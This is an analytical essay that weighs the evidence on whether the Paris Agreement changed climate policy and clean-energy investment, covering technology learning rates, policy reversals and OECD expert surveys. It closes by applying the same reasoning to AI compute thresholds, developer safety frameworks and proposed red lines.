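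The best argument that the pledges affected policy is that net zero changed what officials have to plan for. A government can cut emissions by 20% by burning gas instead of coal, but it can't get to zero that way. Five years after Paris, IDDRI argued that the goal of carbon neutrality had turned a debate about small reductions into one about transforming whole economies. It gave the example of Spain, where being honest about the end of coal helped the government reach a deal with trade unions. IDDRI's argument is plausible, though it is not a neutral source, since it commissioned Yamin's early paper on net zero. Van Coppenolle and colleagues add that even insincere governments can find it hard to go back on what they said once campaigners start quoting them.

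The United States and Brazil suggest that the trap is not very strong. In the United States, Biden set a net-zero target and subsidised clean industry, and Trump abandoned the target and is dismantling the subsidies. Both the pledge and the policies depended on who won the election. Brazil kept its target of net zero by 2050 when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced Bolsonaro, so the target can't explain why its policies then changed a great deal. Lula restored the NDC that Bolsonaro had weakened, and deforestation in the Amazon fell by 31% in 2024.

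## Separating the goal from falling technology costs in clean-energy investment

Annual investment in clean energy has grown by roughly 70% since 2016. Most of the growth seems to come from cheaper solar panels and batteries rather than from the Paris Agreement, though the Agreement's supporters often credit it with the increase. Solar panels and batteries became cheap largely because governments subsidised them, but the most important subsidies are older than the Agreement, and many of them had little to do with the climate.

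### Investment since 2015

In *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), the IEA expects the world to spend $3.4 trillion on energy in 2026. Clean energy here includes renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emissions fuels, efficiency and electrification. The 2016 figures below are approximations based on the changes since then reported in *Global Investment in Clean Energy and Fossil Fuels in 2025* (2025), a summary by the consultancy Andaman Partners.

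| | Clean energy | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $1.3tn | About $1.2tn |
| 2025 | $2.2tn | $1.1tn |
| 2026 | $2.2tn | $1.2tn |

Clean-energy investment grew in 2026, although the table doesn't show it. The IEA estimates growth of 7% in China and the advanced economies and 4% elsewhere. But the agency revises its figures every year and changes the base year for its prices, so headline totals from different editions don't match. For instance, it first estimated solar investment in 2025 at $450 billion and now estimates it at $400 billion.

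Fossil fuels still attracted more investment than clean energy in 2015, but less in 2016. The collapse in oil prices explains this change better than the Paris Agreement does, because it led oil and gas companies to cut their spending on exploration and production by more than 40% between 2014 and 2016. McCarthy, in *Chart*, an article for the news site Canary Media, suggests that the agreement may have galvanised investors, which is consistent with the timing.

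Energy investment also responds slowly to news. The IEA estimates that companies had committed to about three-quarters of this year's spending before the war in the Middle East began. If the share was similar in 2016, companies had committed to most of that year's spending before the Paris conference began.

The shift to clean power was already under way by then. According to the IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2025), the agency's first investment report, which covered 2015, found a "major shift in investment towards low-carbon sources of power generation". Spending on new renewable power had been roughly flat since 2011, but the plants it paid for in 2015 could generate about a third more electricity than those it paid for in 2011.

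China accounts for about a third of the increase in global clean-energy investment since the mid-2010s. Its investment almost doubled between 2015 and 2024, to more than $625 billion, according to the IEA, so it grew by around $300 billion. The world total grew by almost $900 billion between 2016 and 2025. China's share of the total rose from a quarter to about 30%.

### Dollars and gigawatts

China's share is much larger in physical terms than in dollars. The country installs more than half of the world's new wind and solar power and supplies 83% of renewable energy equipment, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies that supports net zero. Chinese developers pay less for panels and turbines, so each dollar they spend adds more capacity.

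The same problem affects comparisons over time. Adding one gigawatt of solar power (roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor) cost about $3 billion in 2015 but $0.7 billion by 2025.

| | 2015 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar investment | $170bn | $400bn | 2.4 times |
| Cost per gigawatt | $3bn | $0.7bn | – |
| Capacity that this buys | 57 GW | 570 GW | 10 times |

The solar panels installed in 2025 would have cost about $1.7 trillion at 2015 prices. Anyone who looks only at spending misses most of the growth in solar power. In 2025 the world added 12% more solar capacity and 39% more wind capacity than the year before, even though spending on renewable power has declined since 2024.

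The IEA's investment figure for electric cars largely reflects the extra cost of buying one instead of a petrol car. As that difference shrinks, each sale adds less to the total. A car that costs the same as its petrol rival adds almost nothing, and many models in China have already reached that point.

Growth in grid spending, by contrast, overstates growth in construction. Spending will rise by nearly 20% in 2026, to about $550 billion, but the price of grid materials has almost doubled in five years, so part of the increase only covers higher prices. The estimate for energy efficiency is also uncertain because researchers can calculate it in several ways, as the IEA's *Tracking energy investment* acknowledges. The $2.2 trillion is therefore a poor measure of how fast the energy system is changing, and capacity and unit costs are better ones.

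### The case for cheap technology

People who doubt that Paris mattered argue that clean-energy investment boomed because factories learned to make solar panels, turbines and batteries very cheaply, and buyers were drawn by the low prices. In their view, the temperature goal played no part in the engineering, and most buyers have probably never read it.

Pakistan, for example, imported a reported 19 GW of solar panels in 2024, equal to about half the capacity of all the power stations on its grid. Families and factories bought many of them to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. In much of Africa, a household with a diesel generator can save money with solar panels and a battery, whatever its government pledged under the Paris Agreement.

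According to the IEA, the growth in clean-energy spending since 2020 was driven first by pandemic recovery packages and then by economic, industrial and security concerns, "not only by climate policies". It adds that cutting emissions is a powerful reason to invest, but often not the main one once a technology is mature and competitive. About 70% of the increase came from net importers of fossil fuels, which gain from burning less regardless of the effect on the climate.

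Technology costs can also explain differences that a global goal can't. Every country adopted the same goal, but wind turbine prices fell by half in China between 2022 and 2025 while they rose in Europe. Clean technologies that are still expensive, such as hydrogen, have grown much less than cheap ones, although net zero probably requires both.

As an account of why people buy solar panels today, this seems mostly right. As an account of how panels became cheap, it is incomplete, because somebody had to buy them when they were expensive. (In a survey of climate experts, respondents expected technology without policy to deliver only 12% of the solution.)

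### How production lowers costs

Engineers describe the fall in costs with a learning rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the learning rate is *L* and the starting cost is *C*, then

cost after *n* doublings = *C* × (1 − *L*)^*n*

Cumulative production means everything manufacturers have ever made, so each doubling takes twice as many panels as the one before. The learning rate for solar panels has averaged roughly 20% since the 1970s. The table starts from 2015, when solar cost $3 billion per gigawatt and the world had about 230 GW of solar capacity. It also shows a faster learning rate of 33%.

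| Doublings | World capacity | Cost per GW at 20% | Cost per GW at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 GW | $3.0bn | $3.0bn |
| 1 | 460 GW | $2.4bn | $2.0bn |
| 2 | 920 GW | $1.9bn | $1.3bn |
| 3 | 1,840 GW | $1.5bn | $0.9bn |
| 4 | 3,680 GW | $1.2bn | $0.6bn |

By the end of 2025 the world had roughly 2,800 GW of solar capacity, after 3.6 doublings. At a learning rate of 20%, a gigawatt would have cost about $1.3 billion. It actually cost $0.7 billion, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 33%. Part of the difference may be temporary. China has more solar factories than it needs and many of its manufacturers are in financial trouble, so some of the recent fall in prices probably came from lower profits rather than better production.

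The formula describes a correlation between cumulative production and costs, but it doesn't prove that production makes costs fall. Costs could also fall because of laboratory research that would have happened anyway, and lower prices then lead people to buy more, which raises production. William Nordhaus, the economist whose remark led to the 2°C figure, has warned that estimated learning rates are usually too high for these reasons.

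Testing whether growing demand lowers costs requires a case where demand grew for reasons unrelated to cost. In a 2022 paper, François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer studied American weapons production during the Second World War, when the government ordered planes and ships because it needed them. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to improvement that came with time. If solar panels are similar, subsidies that enlarged the market lowered costs, but by perhaps half as much as the simple formula implies.

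### Did anything change in 2015?

If Paris transformed these industries, their costs might have started to fall faster afterwards. The table gives rough annual rates of cost change. The earlier solar figure and both wind figures are based on data from the International Renewable Energy Agency, and the battery figures are based on surveys by the research firm BloombergNEF.

| | Yearly fall, 2010–2015 | Yearly fall after 2015 |
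|---|---|---|
| Solar, cost of building a plant | 17% | 14% (to 2025) |
| Battery packs | 20% | 13% (to 2025) |
| Onshore wind, cost of electricity | 6% | 10% (to 2020) |

Solar and battery costs fell more slowly after Paris than before. Wind costs fell faster, but larger turbines and a switch to auctions in which developers compete for contracts could explain that. If expectations raised by Paris had caused the faster fall, they would probably have helped solar and batteries too.

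However, a goal that worked by enlarging markets would make each doubling of capacity arrive sooner, without necessarily changing the learning rate. Solar capacity grew from about 40 GW in 2010 to 230 GW in 2015, doubling about every two years. Since then it has doubled about every three years. Growth has therefore not accelerated, but this isn't a sign that the goal failed, because markets can't keep growing at the same percentage once they are large.

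The one jump that fits the timing of the Paris goal came in 2016, when the world installed about 50% more solar capacity than in 2015. China accounted for most of the increase. It more than doubled its installations as developers rushed to finish projects before an announced mid-2016 cut in the government's guaranteed price for solar power.

Forecasts that proved too low seem to offer better evidence that the Paris goal had an effect. ECIU reports that the world installed 553 GW of solar capacity in 2024, more than 1,500% above the IEA's 2015 forecast. Electric cars exceeded the forecast by 40%.

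The solar forecast was bad for reasons unrelated to the Agreement, though. An overshoot of 1,500% means the actual figure was 16 times the forecast, so the IEA had expected no more than about 35 GW. The world was already installing around 50 GW a year in 2015, so the forecast implied that annual installations of the world's fastest-growing power source would fall. The IEA had made similar mistakes for about a decade, expecting a growing market to level off.

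Extending the old trend would have been just as misleading, because it would have overestimated growth. If solar capacity had kept doubling every two years after 2015, it would have reached about 7,400 GW by 2025, well over twice the actual figure. The forecast makes Paris look very successful and the trend makes it look disappointing, but neither is a believable estimate of what would have happened without the agreement.

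### Who made solar power cheap

The best-known attempt to separate the causes of the fall in solar panel costs is a 2018 study by Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an equation for a panel's cost using factors such as its efficiency, the amount and price of its silicon, and the size of the factory, then calculated how much changes in each factor contributed to the decline between 1980 and 2012. Improved efficiency contributed the most, accounting for almost a quarter of the decline.

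The researchers also found that research and development contributed most to these changes over the whole period, and that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. They attributed about 60% of the decline to policies that helped the market grow, because a growing market pays for private research and bigger factories. This is strong evidence that governments helped make solar power cheap. But the study ends in 2012, so none of the 60% can be an effect of Paris.

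Germany probably did the most to create that market. A law passed in 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at a fixed price for 20 years, an arrangement known as a feed-in tariff. The price was about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price of electricity, and consumers paid the difference through their bills. Investors could therefore calculate the income from solar panels before buying them. The guaranteed price for new installations fell each year, which pressed manufacturers to cut costs. In 2010 Germany installed more than 40% of the world's new solar capacity.

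Chinese companies supplied many of the panels. Local governments helped them with land and tax breaks, and state banks lent them money. By 2010, Chinese companies made about half of the world's solar cells. When European governments started cutting their subsidies, China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011, which gave its manufacturers customers at home. The country had begun subsidising electric vehicles in 2009, partly to reduce oil imports and air pollution and partly because Chinese carmakers had little hope of catching up with foreign rivals in petrol engines.

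The United States contributed much of the early research and has subsidised wind power through the tax system since 1992. The 30% tax credit for solar power dates from 2006. The extension that lifted solar shares in the week after Paris was part of a budget deal in which Republicans won an end to the ban on exporting crude oil, so Congress does not appear to have been acting on a temperature goal.

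| Policy | Began | Main aims | Link to the Paris goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| German feed-in tariff | 2000 | Climate, more renewable power | None, though the law named global warming |
| Chinese support for solar and electric cars | 2000s | New industries, fewer oil imports, cleaner air | None at the start |
| US tax credits | 1992 (wind), 2006 (solar) | Domestic energy, jobs | None |
| EU limits on car emissions for 2020 | 2009 | Climate | None |
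| EU limits on car emissions for 2025 and 2030 | 2019 | Climate | The law cites the Agreement |
| US Inflation Reduction Act | 2022 | Emissions, jobs, competition with China | Indirect, through the US climate target |
| European renewables push after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 2022 | Replacing Russian gas | Secondary |

Electric and plug-in hybrid cars rose from 3% of new cars in the EU in 2019 to more than 10% in 2020, as carmakers rushed to meet an emissions limit set by a 2009 law. It would be easy to credit the wrong policy for this rise, because the EU had just passed a newer law that cites the Paris Agreement. The newer law is still one of the more plausible examples of Paris affecting a market, since it gave carmakers years of notice that they would have to sell many more electric cars. The EU later set a 100% cut in new cars' emissions for 2035, and has now announced that it will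 relax this to 90%.

Concern about the climate helped to make solar power cheap, at least in Germany. But the German law of 2000 aimed to double the share of renewable energy by 2010 and did not derive that target from a limit on warming, although the EU had adopted 2°C as a standard in 1996.

### Targets and costs can reinforce each other

Defenders of Paris can reply that policy and cheap technology reinforce each other, so there is no need to choose between them. Targets lead governments to support clean energy, which enlarges the market and lowers costs. Lower costs then make it easier for governments to adopt stronger targets. Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2025* (2025) credits "decades of policy and innovation" for cheaper wind, solar and batteries, without trying to separate the two.

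A small calculation gives some idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the Paris goal led governments to support 10% more solar power than they otherwise would have. With a learning rate of 20%, 10% more cumulative production lowers costs by about 3%. If people buy 1.5% more whenever the price falls by 1%, they buy about 4.5% more, which lowers costs again. After all the rounds, the original 10% increase grows to about 19%. If only half of the learning rate is a true effect of production, as in the wartime data, it grows to about 13%.

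So the feedback could make a modest boost from Paris up to twice as large. But it amplifies every other boost in the same way, including the German tariffs and the Chinese loans, which came first, when the market was so small that a few gigawatts could double it. Doubling the world's solar capacity took 40 GW in 2010 and would take 2,800 GW today.

The Paris Agreement could also have worked by changing manufacturers' expectations. A company that expects governments to tighten climate policy for 30 years may build a bigger factory than one that expects subsidies to end at the next election. Manufacturers, like the funds, face a stag hunt, in which investing pays off only if enough others do the same. Bigger factories would lower costs even before any government acted. Board papers and loan applications from 2016 to 2018 could show whether battery and panel makers planned their expansion around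 the Agreement, but researchers don't seem to have collected them.

Another kind of evidence is whether targets came before or after market growth. In 2020 China set a wind and solar capacity target for 2030, and it met the target in 2024. India met its goal of 50% non-fossil generating capacity in 2025, five years early. A target met this early can't have determined how much developers built in its final years, and it may have been only a cautious forecast. It could still have helped at first by reassuring investors. If a target did enlarge a market, governments would likely miss it or barely meet it, and they would hold extra auctions or raise subsidies as the deadline approached.

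Technologies that remain expensive provide a further test. If the goal drives investment, some should go to carbon capture and to hydrogen made from renewable electricity, even though few people would build either kind of plant just to save money. Investment in carbon capture was more than $5 billion in 2025, 17 times as much as in 2020, and the IEA expects nearly $10 billion of investment in low-emissions hydrogen in 2026. The growth began around the time of the net-zero pledges, and Europe, where the pledges are strongest, accounts for about 45% of the spending on carbon capture. Both facts are consistent with the goal having an effect.

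But together these two make up about 0.7% of clean-energy investment, and around 90% of announced carbon capture projects still lack final financing. This suggests that governments and companies are much less willing to pay for net zero when the technology brings no other benefit. The goal may also have increased spending on solar power and electric cars, so it could explain more than 0.7% of the total.

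### What happened when the United States reversed course

In July 2025 the United States passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which phases out tax credits for wind and solar power. New federal permitting rules have also made projects riskier. The IEA expects American investment in solar power to fall by a fifth in 2026 and investment in all low-emissions power to fall by 6%. In 2024 developers approved more than $5 billion of offshore wind farms, and they have approved none since. Investment in fossil-fuel power is rising by 60%, mostly because data centres need electricity and their owners are ordering gas turbines.

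Withdrawing support had a clear effect but did not stop the boom. Solar power still receives nearly 40% of investment in American power generation. The Energy Transitions Commission counts 21 GW of clean-energy projects cancelled since January 2025, but finds that renewable growth slowed by only 2%. These figures support the view that clean technology is now cheap enough to grow without much help.

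It is too early to be sure, because the law led developers to bring work forward. Projects that begin construction after 4 July 2026 lose the credits unless they are running by the end of 2027. Investment in American wind power is rising by 8% this year despite the collapse offshore, as developers finish projects on land. The figures for 2027 and 2028 will be a better guide.

The law also allows a useful comparison, because it took tax credits away from solar developers but largely spared batteries. Only solar investment fell; American spending on grid batteries has reached $26 billion and now exceeds spending on wind power. Both industries faced the same president and the same exit from the Paris Agreement, which suggests that the credits mattered far more than membership of the treaty. The comparison isn't perfect, since battery prices were also falling faster and data centres need reliable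 power.

China had a similar drop in installations, although its commitment to the Paris goal had not changed. In 2025 it exposed new wind and solar projects to market prices, and developers again rushed to beat the deadline. Additions in the second half of the year were 28% lower than a year earlier, and solar installations in the first quarter of 2026 were down 31%. The pricing change was enough to shrink the world's largest solar market, at least for a while.

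### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

Before the war in the Middle East began at the end of February 2026, Asian countries bought 80–90% of the energy that Gulf producers exported, and much of it passed through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait's closure gave them an urgent reason to use less oil and gas, unrelated to the Paris temperature goal.

Some buyers reacted to the war within weeks. The Philippines declared an energy emergency in March, and its imports of Chinese solar panels in the first quarter were triple their 2025 level. Fifteen African countries together imported more than $400 million worth of panels in the quarter, compared with $650 million in all of 2025. In India, where cooking gas ran short, sales of induction stoves rose at least tenfold. But two of the quarter's three months came before the war, so some of the growth in solar imports must have had other causes.

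Large projects take longer, and the IEA's totals for 2026 mostly reflect decisions made before the crisis. The agency expects higher interest rates to hurt renewables. A solar farm costs a lot to build and almost nothing to run, so its owner must borrow most of the money upfront, while a gas plant's owner spends much of it later on fuel. The war has therefore raised the cost of replacing gas, through higher interest rates, as well as the price of gas.

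Energy security has been a large part of the motive for clean-energy investment for years. The IEA estimates that investments since 2015 in renewables, nuclear power, electrification and efficiency saved five importing regions about $260 billion in fuel imports in 2025, including about $110 billion for China. Governments could justify much of that spending even if they were not concerned about climate change.

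Coal helps to tell the two motives apart, because a government that wants to limit warming should avoid it, while one that mainly wants to avoid imports may burn its own. IEA director Fatih Birol said in *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) that countries are turning to domestic resources, from renewables and nuclear to coal, oil and gas. Investment in coal supply is set to reach $180 billion in 2026, the most since 2012, with China accounting for nearly 70% of it. Down To Earth's *China leads global energy investments in 2025, developing countries still face barriers* (2025) reports that India's investment in renewable power grew from $13 billion in 2015 to $37 billion in 2025, while its fossil-fuel investment grew from $41 billion to $49 billion. Investing in both fits the aim of cheap and secure energy much better than the aim of staying within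 a carbon budget.

The same split appeared at the climate talks in Antalya, where governments failed to agree on a goal for electricity to supply 35% of the world's energy use by 2035. Yet Evans reports that many countries are now turning to electrification to make their energy supplies more secure.

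## Weighing experts' judgments of a world without Paris

Nobody can observe climate policy in a world without the Paris Agreement, so in 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked officials and outside experts to imagine one. On average, they thought governments would have cared less about the climate and adopted weaker policies. This is weak evidence that the Agreement mattered, because many respondents work on the policy they were judging, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the decline they imagined in a world without it.

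### Why ask people?

Comparisons between countries and forecasts from earlier trends have not settled what Paris changed. People who worked on climate policy may know things that neither method can pick up. For example, an official might remember that a minister raised a target because a UN deadline was approaching. The OECD's *Overview and policy highlights* (2025) argues for asking such people on the grounds that much of the Agreement's effect works through negotiations and institutions and is hard to count.

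These experts will never find out whether they were right, because nobody will ever see 2024 without Paris. A weather forecaster who is too confident about rain, by contrast, learns this within days. The OECD could still have tested how well its respondents judge uncertain things in general. According to the OECD's *The survey* (2025), it considered questions with checkable answers, such as whether Bitcoin would be above €110,000 in two weeks, but worried that they would put busy people off.

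### What the respondents thought

Governments sent in 70 responses from 64 countries, mostly about their own national policies, and 178 experts outside government judged the world as a whole. Respondents chose one of six answers to each statement, such as that cutting emissions is a policy priority or that climate policies are stringent. The OECD scored the answers from 0% for "strongly disagree" to 100% for "strongly agree". Respondents answered once for 2015 and twice each for 2024, 2030 and 2040, once with the Paris Agreement and once without it.

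The scores below, from the OECD's *The added value of the Paris Agreement* (2025), are averages, not the shares of people who agree. A score of 60% could mean that everyone "somewhat agrees", or that six in ten strongly agree and the other four strongly disagree.

| | 2015 | 2024 with Paris | 2024 without Paris | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials: climate is a national priority | 66% | 84% | 51% | 33 |
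| Officials: national policies are stringent | 46% | 70% | 41% | 29 |
| Outside experts: climate is an international priority | 63% | 65% | 45% | 20 |
| Outside experts: policies worldwide are stringent | 36% | 52% | 32% | 20 |

Officials expected the priority score to reach 89% by 2040 with Paris, but to stay between 50% and 60% without it. The outside experts' answers with and without Paris differ by far more than the sampling error. Another group of similar people would therefore probably give similar answers, but this doesn't show that the answers are right.

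Each gap has two parts, the rise respondents saw between 2015 and 2024 and the fall they think would have happened without Paris. When officials rated how high a priority climate was, the rise was 18 points and the fall 15. For the outside experts, the figures were 2 and 18, which is why the OECD concludes that the Agreement's main contribution to the international agenda was to prevent a decline in attention. But the fall is larger than the rise in only this one of the four rows. On stringency, most of the gap comes from the tightening of policies that respondents think took place.

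### The imagined decline

The outside experts also gave scores for 2000, which allows a different counterfactual based on the trend before Paris. They scored climate as an international priority at 35% in 2000 and 63% in 2015, a rise of nearly 2 points a year. The table shows what the scores would have been in 2024 if that trend, and the slower one for stringency, had continued.

| Outside experts' scores for 2024 | With Paris | Without Paris, as they imagined it | Without Paris, on the 2000–2015 trend |
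|---|---|---|---|
| Climate is an international priority | 65% | 45% | 79% |
| Policies worldwide are stringent | 52% | 32% | 45% |

Measured against the trend before Paris, the agreement seems to have lowered attention to the climate by 14 points instead of raising it by 20. Its effect on stringency is still positive, but falls from 20 points to 7. The trend is a poor baseline too, since scores can't go above 100% and few people think Paris made governments care less. But the size of the effect, and even its direction, depends on what people assume would have happened without Paris.

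The best argument for a decline is that a failed Paris conference would have been a shock in itself, and Trump's election, a pandemic and a war in Europe soon followed. But the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, and governments still kept adopting more climate policies.

The OECD also let each respondent decide what the world without Paris looked like. One may have imagined a weaker treaty in 2017 and another no climate diplomacy at all, so the average combines answers to different questions.

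### Who answered, and how

Most of the government responses gave the official position of a ministry or agency. A climate ministry has little reason to report that its own policies are weak, or that ten years of diplomacy changed nothing. About four in five of the outside experts were academics, and ten of the 178 worked for the OECD. The OECD has a stake too, because it hopes evidence of the Agreement's benefits will help "maintain the momentum" for climate action.

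Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni (2017), in *Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations*, surveyed 656 experts and found that those more involved in the talks were more optimistic about them, especially when the question was general. They concluded that involvement changes people's views and that optimists are also more likely to stay involved. The question of whether climate is a "policy priority" is also very general.

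The government sample also has big gaps. No official from the United States, India or Russia responded, and China's single response counted as much as the one from Saint Kitts and Nevis.

Parts of the design may have pushed people towards reporting an effect. An invitation posted by a network of climate modellers, IAMC's *OECD questionnaire on the transformative effect of the Paris Agreement* (2025), had that phrase in its title, so respondents could guess what the researchers expected. They then scored the worlds with and without Paris in the same questionnaire, with no "don't know" option. In one version of its analysis, the OECD also gave less weight to people who seemed disengaged. Anyone who gave the same answer for every year and in both worlds counted for only 40–60% as much, which would penalise a careful respondent who really thought that nothing had changed. (The averages above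 don't seem to use these weights.)

Respondents were also scoring 2015 from memory, ten years later. Those who see Paris as a turning point may remember the years before it as worse than they were, which would exaggerate the rise.

Finally, the scores don't measure how much difference Paris made. The OECD reports average agreement of 76–79% that Paris strengthened national targets, and of 68–76% that it lowered emissions. Someone who thinks Paris cut emissions by 0.5% and someone who thinks it cut them by 20% could both strongly agree that it lowered them. The scores are therefore compatible with the emissions record, in which an effect of a few per cent would not be visible. The OECD could have asked for numbers, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues did in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*. Their experts gave probabilities for the level of emissions in 2100 under business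 as usual and under a policy scenario.

### The 12% for technology

The OECD's finding that technology without policy would deliver only 12% of the solution should also be read with some care, because it is an average of respondents' judgments. In the OECD's *Enabling success and transformative change* (2025), respondents divided 100 points among seven ways of closing the gap between current emissions and the NDCs, and did the same for the gap between the NDCs and a 1.5°C path. Technological progress without policy support got 11–12 points on average. Market-based instruments (such as carbon taxes), regulations and support for green innovation together got 61–67 points.

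A respondent with no opinion who split the points evenly would have given each option about 14. Technology's 12% is close to that, and splitting it into two options, such as cheaper power and cheaper batteries, would probably have raised its total. Respondents also disagreed a lot about technology. The policy result is more informative, because an even split would have given those three options only 43 points.

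The question was also about future emissions cuts. It is no guide to how much cheap solar panels contributed to the progress since 2015.

### Which pledges experts believe

Experts' judgments are more useful when events will eventually prove them right or wrong. Between September 2020 and January 2021, David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries about whether governments would keep their pledges. Respondents rated the EU's pledge as the most credible, followed by those of China, Australia, South Africa and India, with the United States and Brazil last, according to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*

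Victor thought the results showed that the Agreement was "working pretty well", because the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones. But the same people rated both boldness and credibility, so anyone with a high opinion of a government would tend to score it well on both. When the researchers used an outside measure of boldness, based on what each country would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C, bolder pledges were less credible.

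Negotiators were more optimistic than scientists about their own countries, but the two groups mostly agreed about other countries. The negotiators may have known their own governments better. But Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals* concedes that people in their position are often overconfident and may have incentives to overstate their country's credibility. The officials who answered the OECD's survey had similar incentives.

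The experts' doubts about the United States look justified now that it has left the Agreement again. At the time, Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News, in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, that the country's poor rating was partly because the survey took place during Trump's first administration.

A government may promise only what it was going to do anyway, so even a credible pledge is not evidence that Paris had an effect.

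### How much warming climate scientists expect

Wynes, Davis and colleagues surveyed 211 IPCC authors in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024). The median respondent expected 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and 86% expected more than 2°C. The survey adds little to the projections, because 2.7°C was a widely cited estimate of warming under current policies, and many respondents may have just repeated it.

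Their answers also don't fit together well. Someone whose best guess is 2.7°C should put the chance of reaching 3°C below 50%, but the median answer was 50%. The median author also expected the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide in 2075, which goes with less than 2°C of warming in the IPCC's scenarios. If climate scientists struggle to give consistent answers about the future, it is reasonable to be wary of precise-looking scores for a past without Paris.

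### Did expectations change in 2015?

To show that Paris changed expectations, researchers would have to ask the same question before and after December 2015, preferably of the same people. The OECD describes one survey that comes close. Sandalow, Benes and Augustin questioned 278 people just before and just after the conference, most of them investors and energy or infrastructure experts from the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked national policies, such as support for renewables, as the strongest influence on climate finance, and elements of the Paris deal, including the temperature goal, as the second strongest. But this ranking doesn't show whether anyone's expectations changed between the two dates.

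The surveys of expected warming do not show whether Paris changed expectations. Wynes and colleagues cite one in which 60% of the IPCC's physical-science authors thought 3°C or more was likely, and another in which 77% of authors and editors expected at least 2.5°C. The two surveys asked different groups about different thresholds, so comparing them would not reveal a trend. Wynes and colleagues plan to repeat their own survey, which could show whether the American exit lowered expectations, but they started too late to capture any change in 2015. Share prices are a better record of what people expected in December 2015, although they also reflect many other things.

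Experiments don't need a record from 2015, because researchers create their own comparison group. The OECD summarises two that are relevant to Paris. Tingley and Tomz (2020) randomly assigned Americans to scenarios in which their country had either joined the Agreement or stayed out. Support for climate policies was 14–29 percentage points higher in the scenario where the country had joined, though only when the policies had moderate costs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had people set a group target, pledge money towards it and then decide how much to contribute. Adding a review raised pledges much more than contributions, which resembles the gap between governments' net-zero pledges and their policies.

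Both experiments assigned participants to groups at random, so the difference between groups is a real effect. But voters answering a hypothetical question and players in a laboratory may behave very differently from governments.

### Adding up the research

Raiser, Kornek and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Paris Agreement effective?*, reviewed academics' views of the Agreement. Their search for papers from 2016 to June 2019 produced 3,711 results, of which they kept 292. They recorded each paper's reasons for expecting the Agreement to succeed or fail. The evidence was mixed, and reasons for optimism were often accompanied by obstacles that were more concrete. It remained unclear how far the Agreement's structure could itself lead governments to promise much more. They thought the Agreement's most promising route to success was spreading shared norms.

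Their review describes arguments rather than adding up measured effects, because most of the papers came out before there was much to measure. The team also left out most models of future emissions, including estimates of how much the NDCs would reduce warming.

The OECD's respondents gave peer pressure and the five-year cycle of stronger pledges average scores of 61–73% as sources of the Agreement's value. In a follow-up study, *Understanding Pledge and Review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland looked at research on reviews under five other international systems, including the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews and the International Monetary Fund's consultations with its members. They found that reviews alone give governments few incentives to make significant policy changes. This seems better evidence than the OECD's scores because it draws on how governments responded to actual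 reviews. It also fits with the lack of improvement in current-policy projections since 2021.

### How far to change one's mind

Someone who is undecided about Paris can estimate how much the OECD survey should change their mind. They would compare how likely these answers would be if Paris had strengthened climate policy with how likely they would be if it had not. Suppose the chances are 95% and 75%, with the second high because of who answered and how. The probability that Paris strengthened policy then rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75) = 56%. If a better survey of more neutral people lowered the second figure to 20%, the same answers would raise the probability to 83%.

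Answers that go against the respondents' interests deserve more weight. People who work on climate policy have some reason to believe that it has moved up the world's agenda, but the outside experts gave almost the same score for 2024 as for 2015. Specific memories also deserve more weight than general impressions, because researchers can check them against documents and other people's accounts.

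Interviews that collect such memories could show that Paris influenced particular decisions, and might separate the influence of the 1.5°C aim from that of the treaty. The OECD's scores can't separate the two, because the survey had no separate question about the temperature goal.

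## Applying the evidence to a threshold for AI

Governments, companies and campaigners have also proposed thresholds for AI, which developers should not cross, or should cross only with extra precautions. Existing thresholds have led companies to publish safety plans and add some safeguards, but there is hardly any evidence that they have slowed any developer down. The most likely example is a delay that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in November 2026, but that delay has several other possible explanations.

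### Four kinds of threshold

The EU's AI Act uses training compute, the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are short pieces of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10^25. Crossing the line is legal, but the developer must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, and report serious incidents.

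Developers' own safety frameworks mostly define thresholds by dangerous capabilities. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Red lines are outright bans on particular uses or behaviours of AI. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which called on governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. Its examples included a ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons. With a few weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement, though Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU is interested in a global deal.

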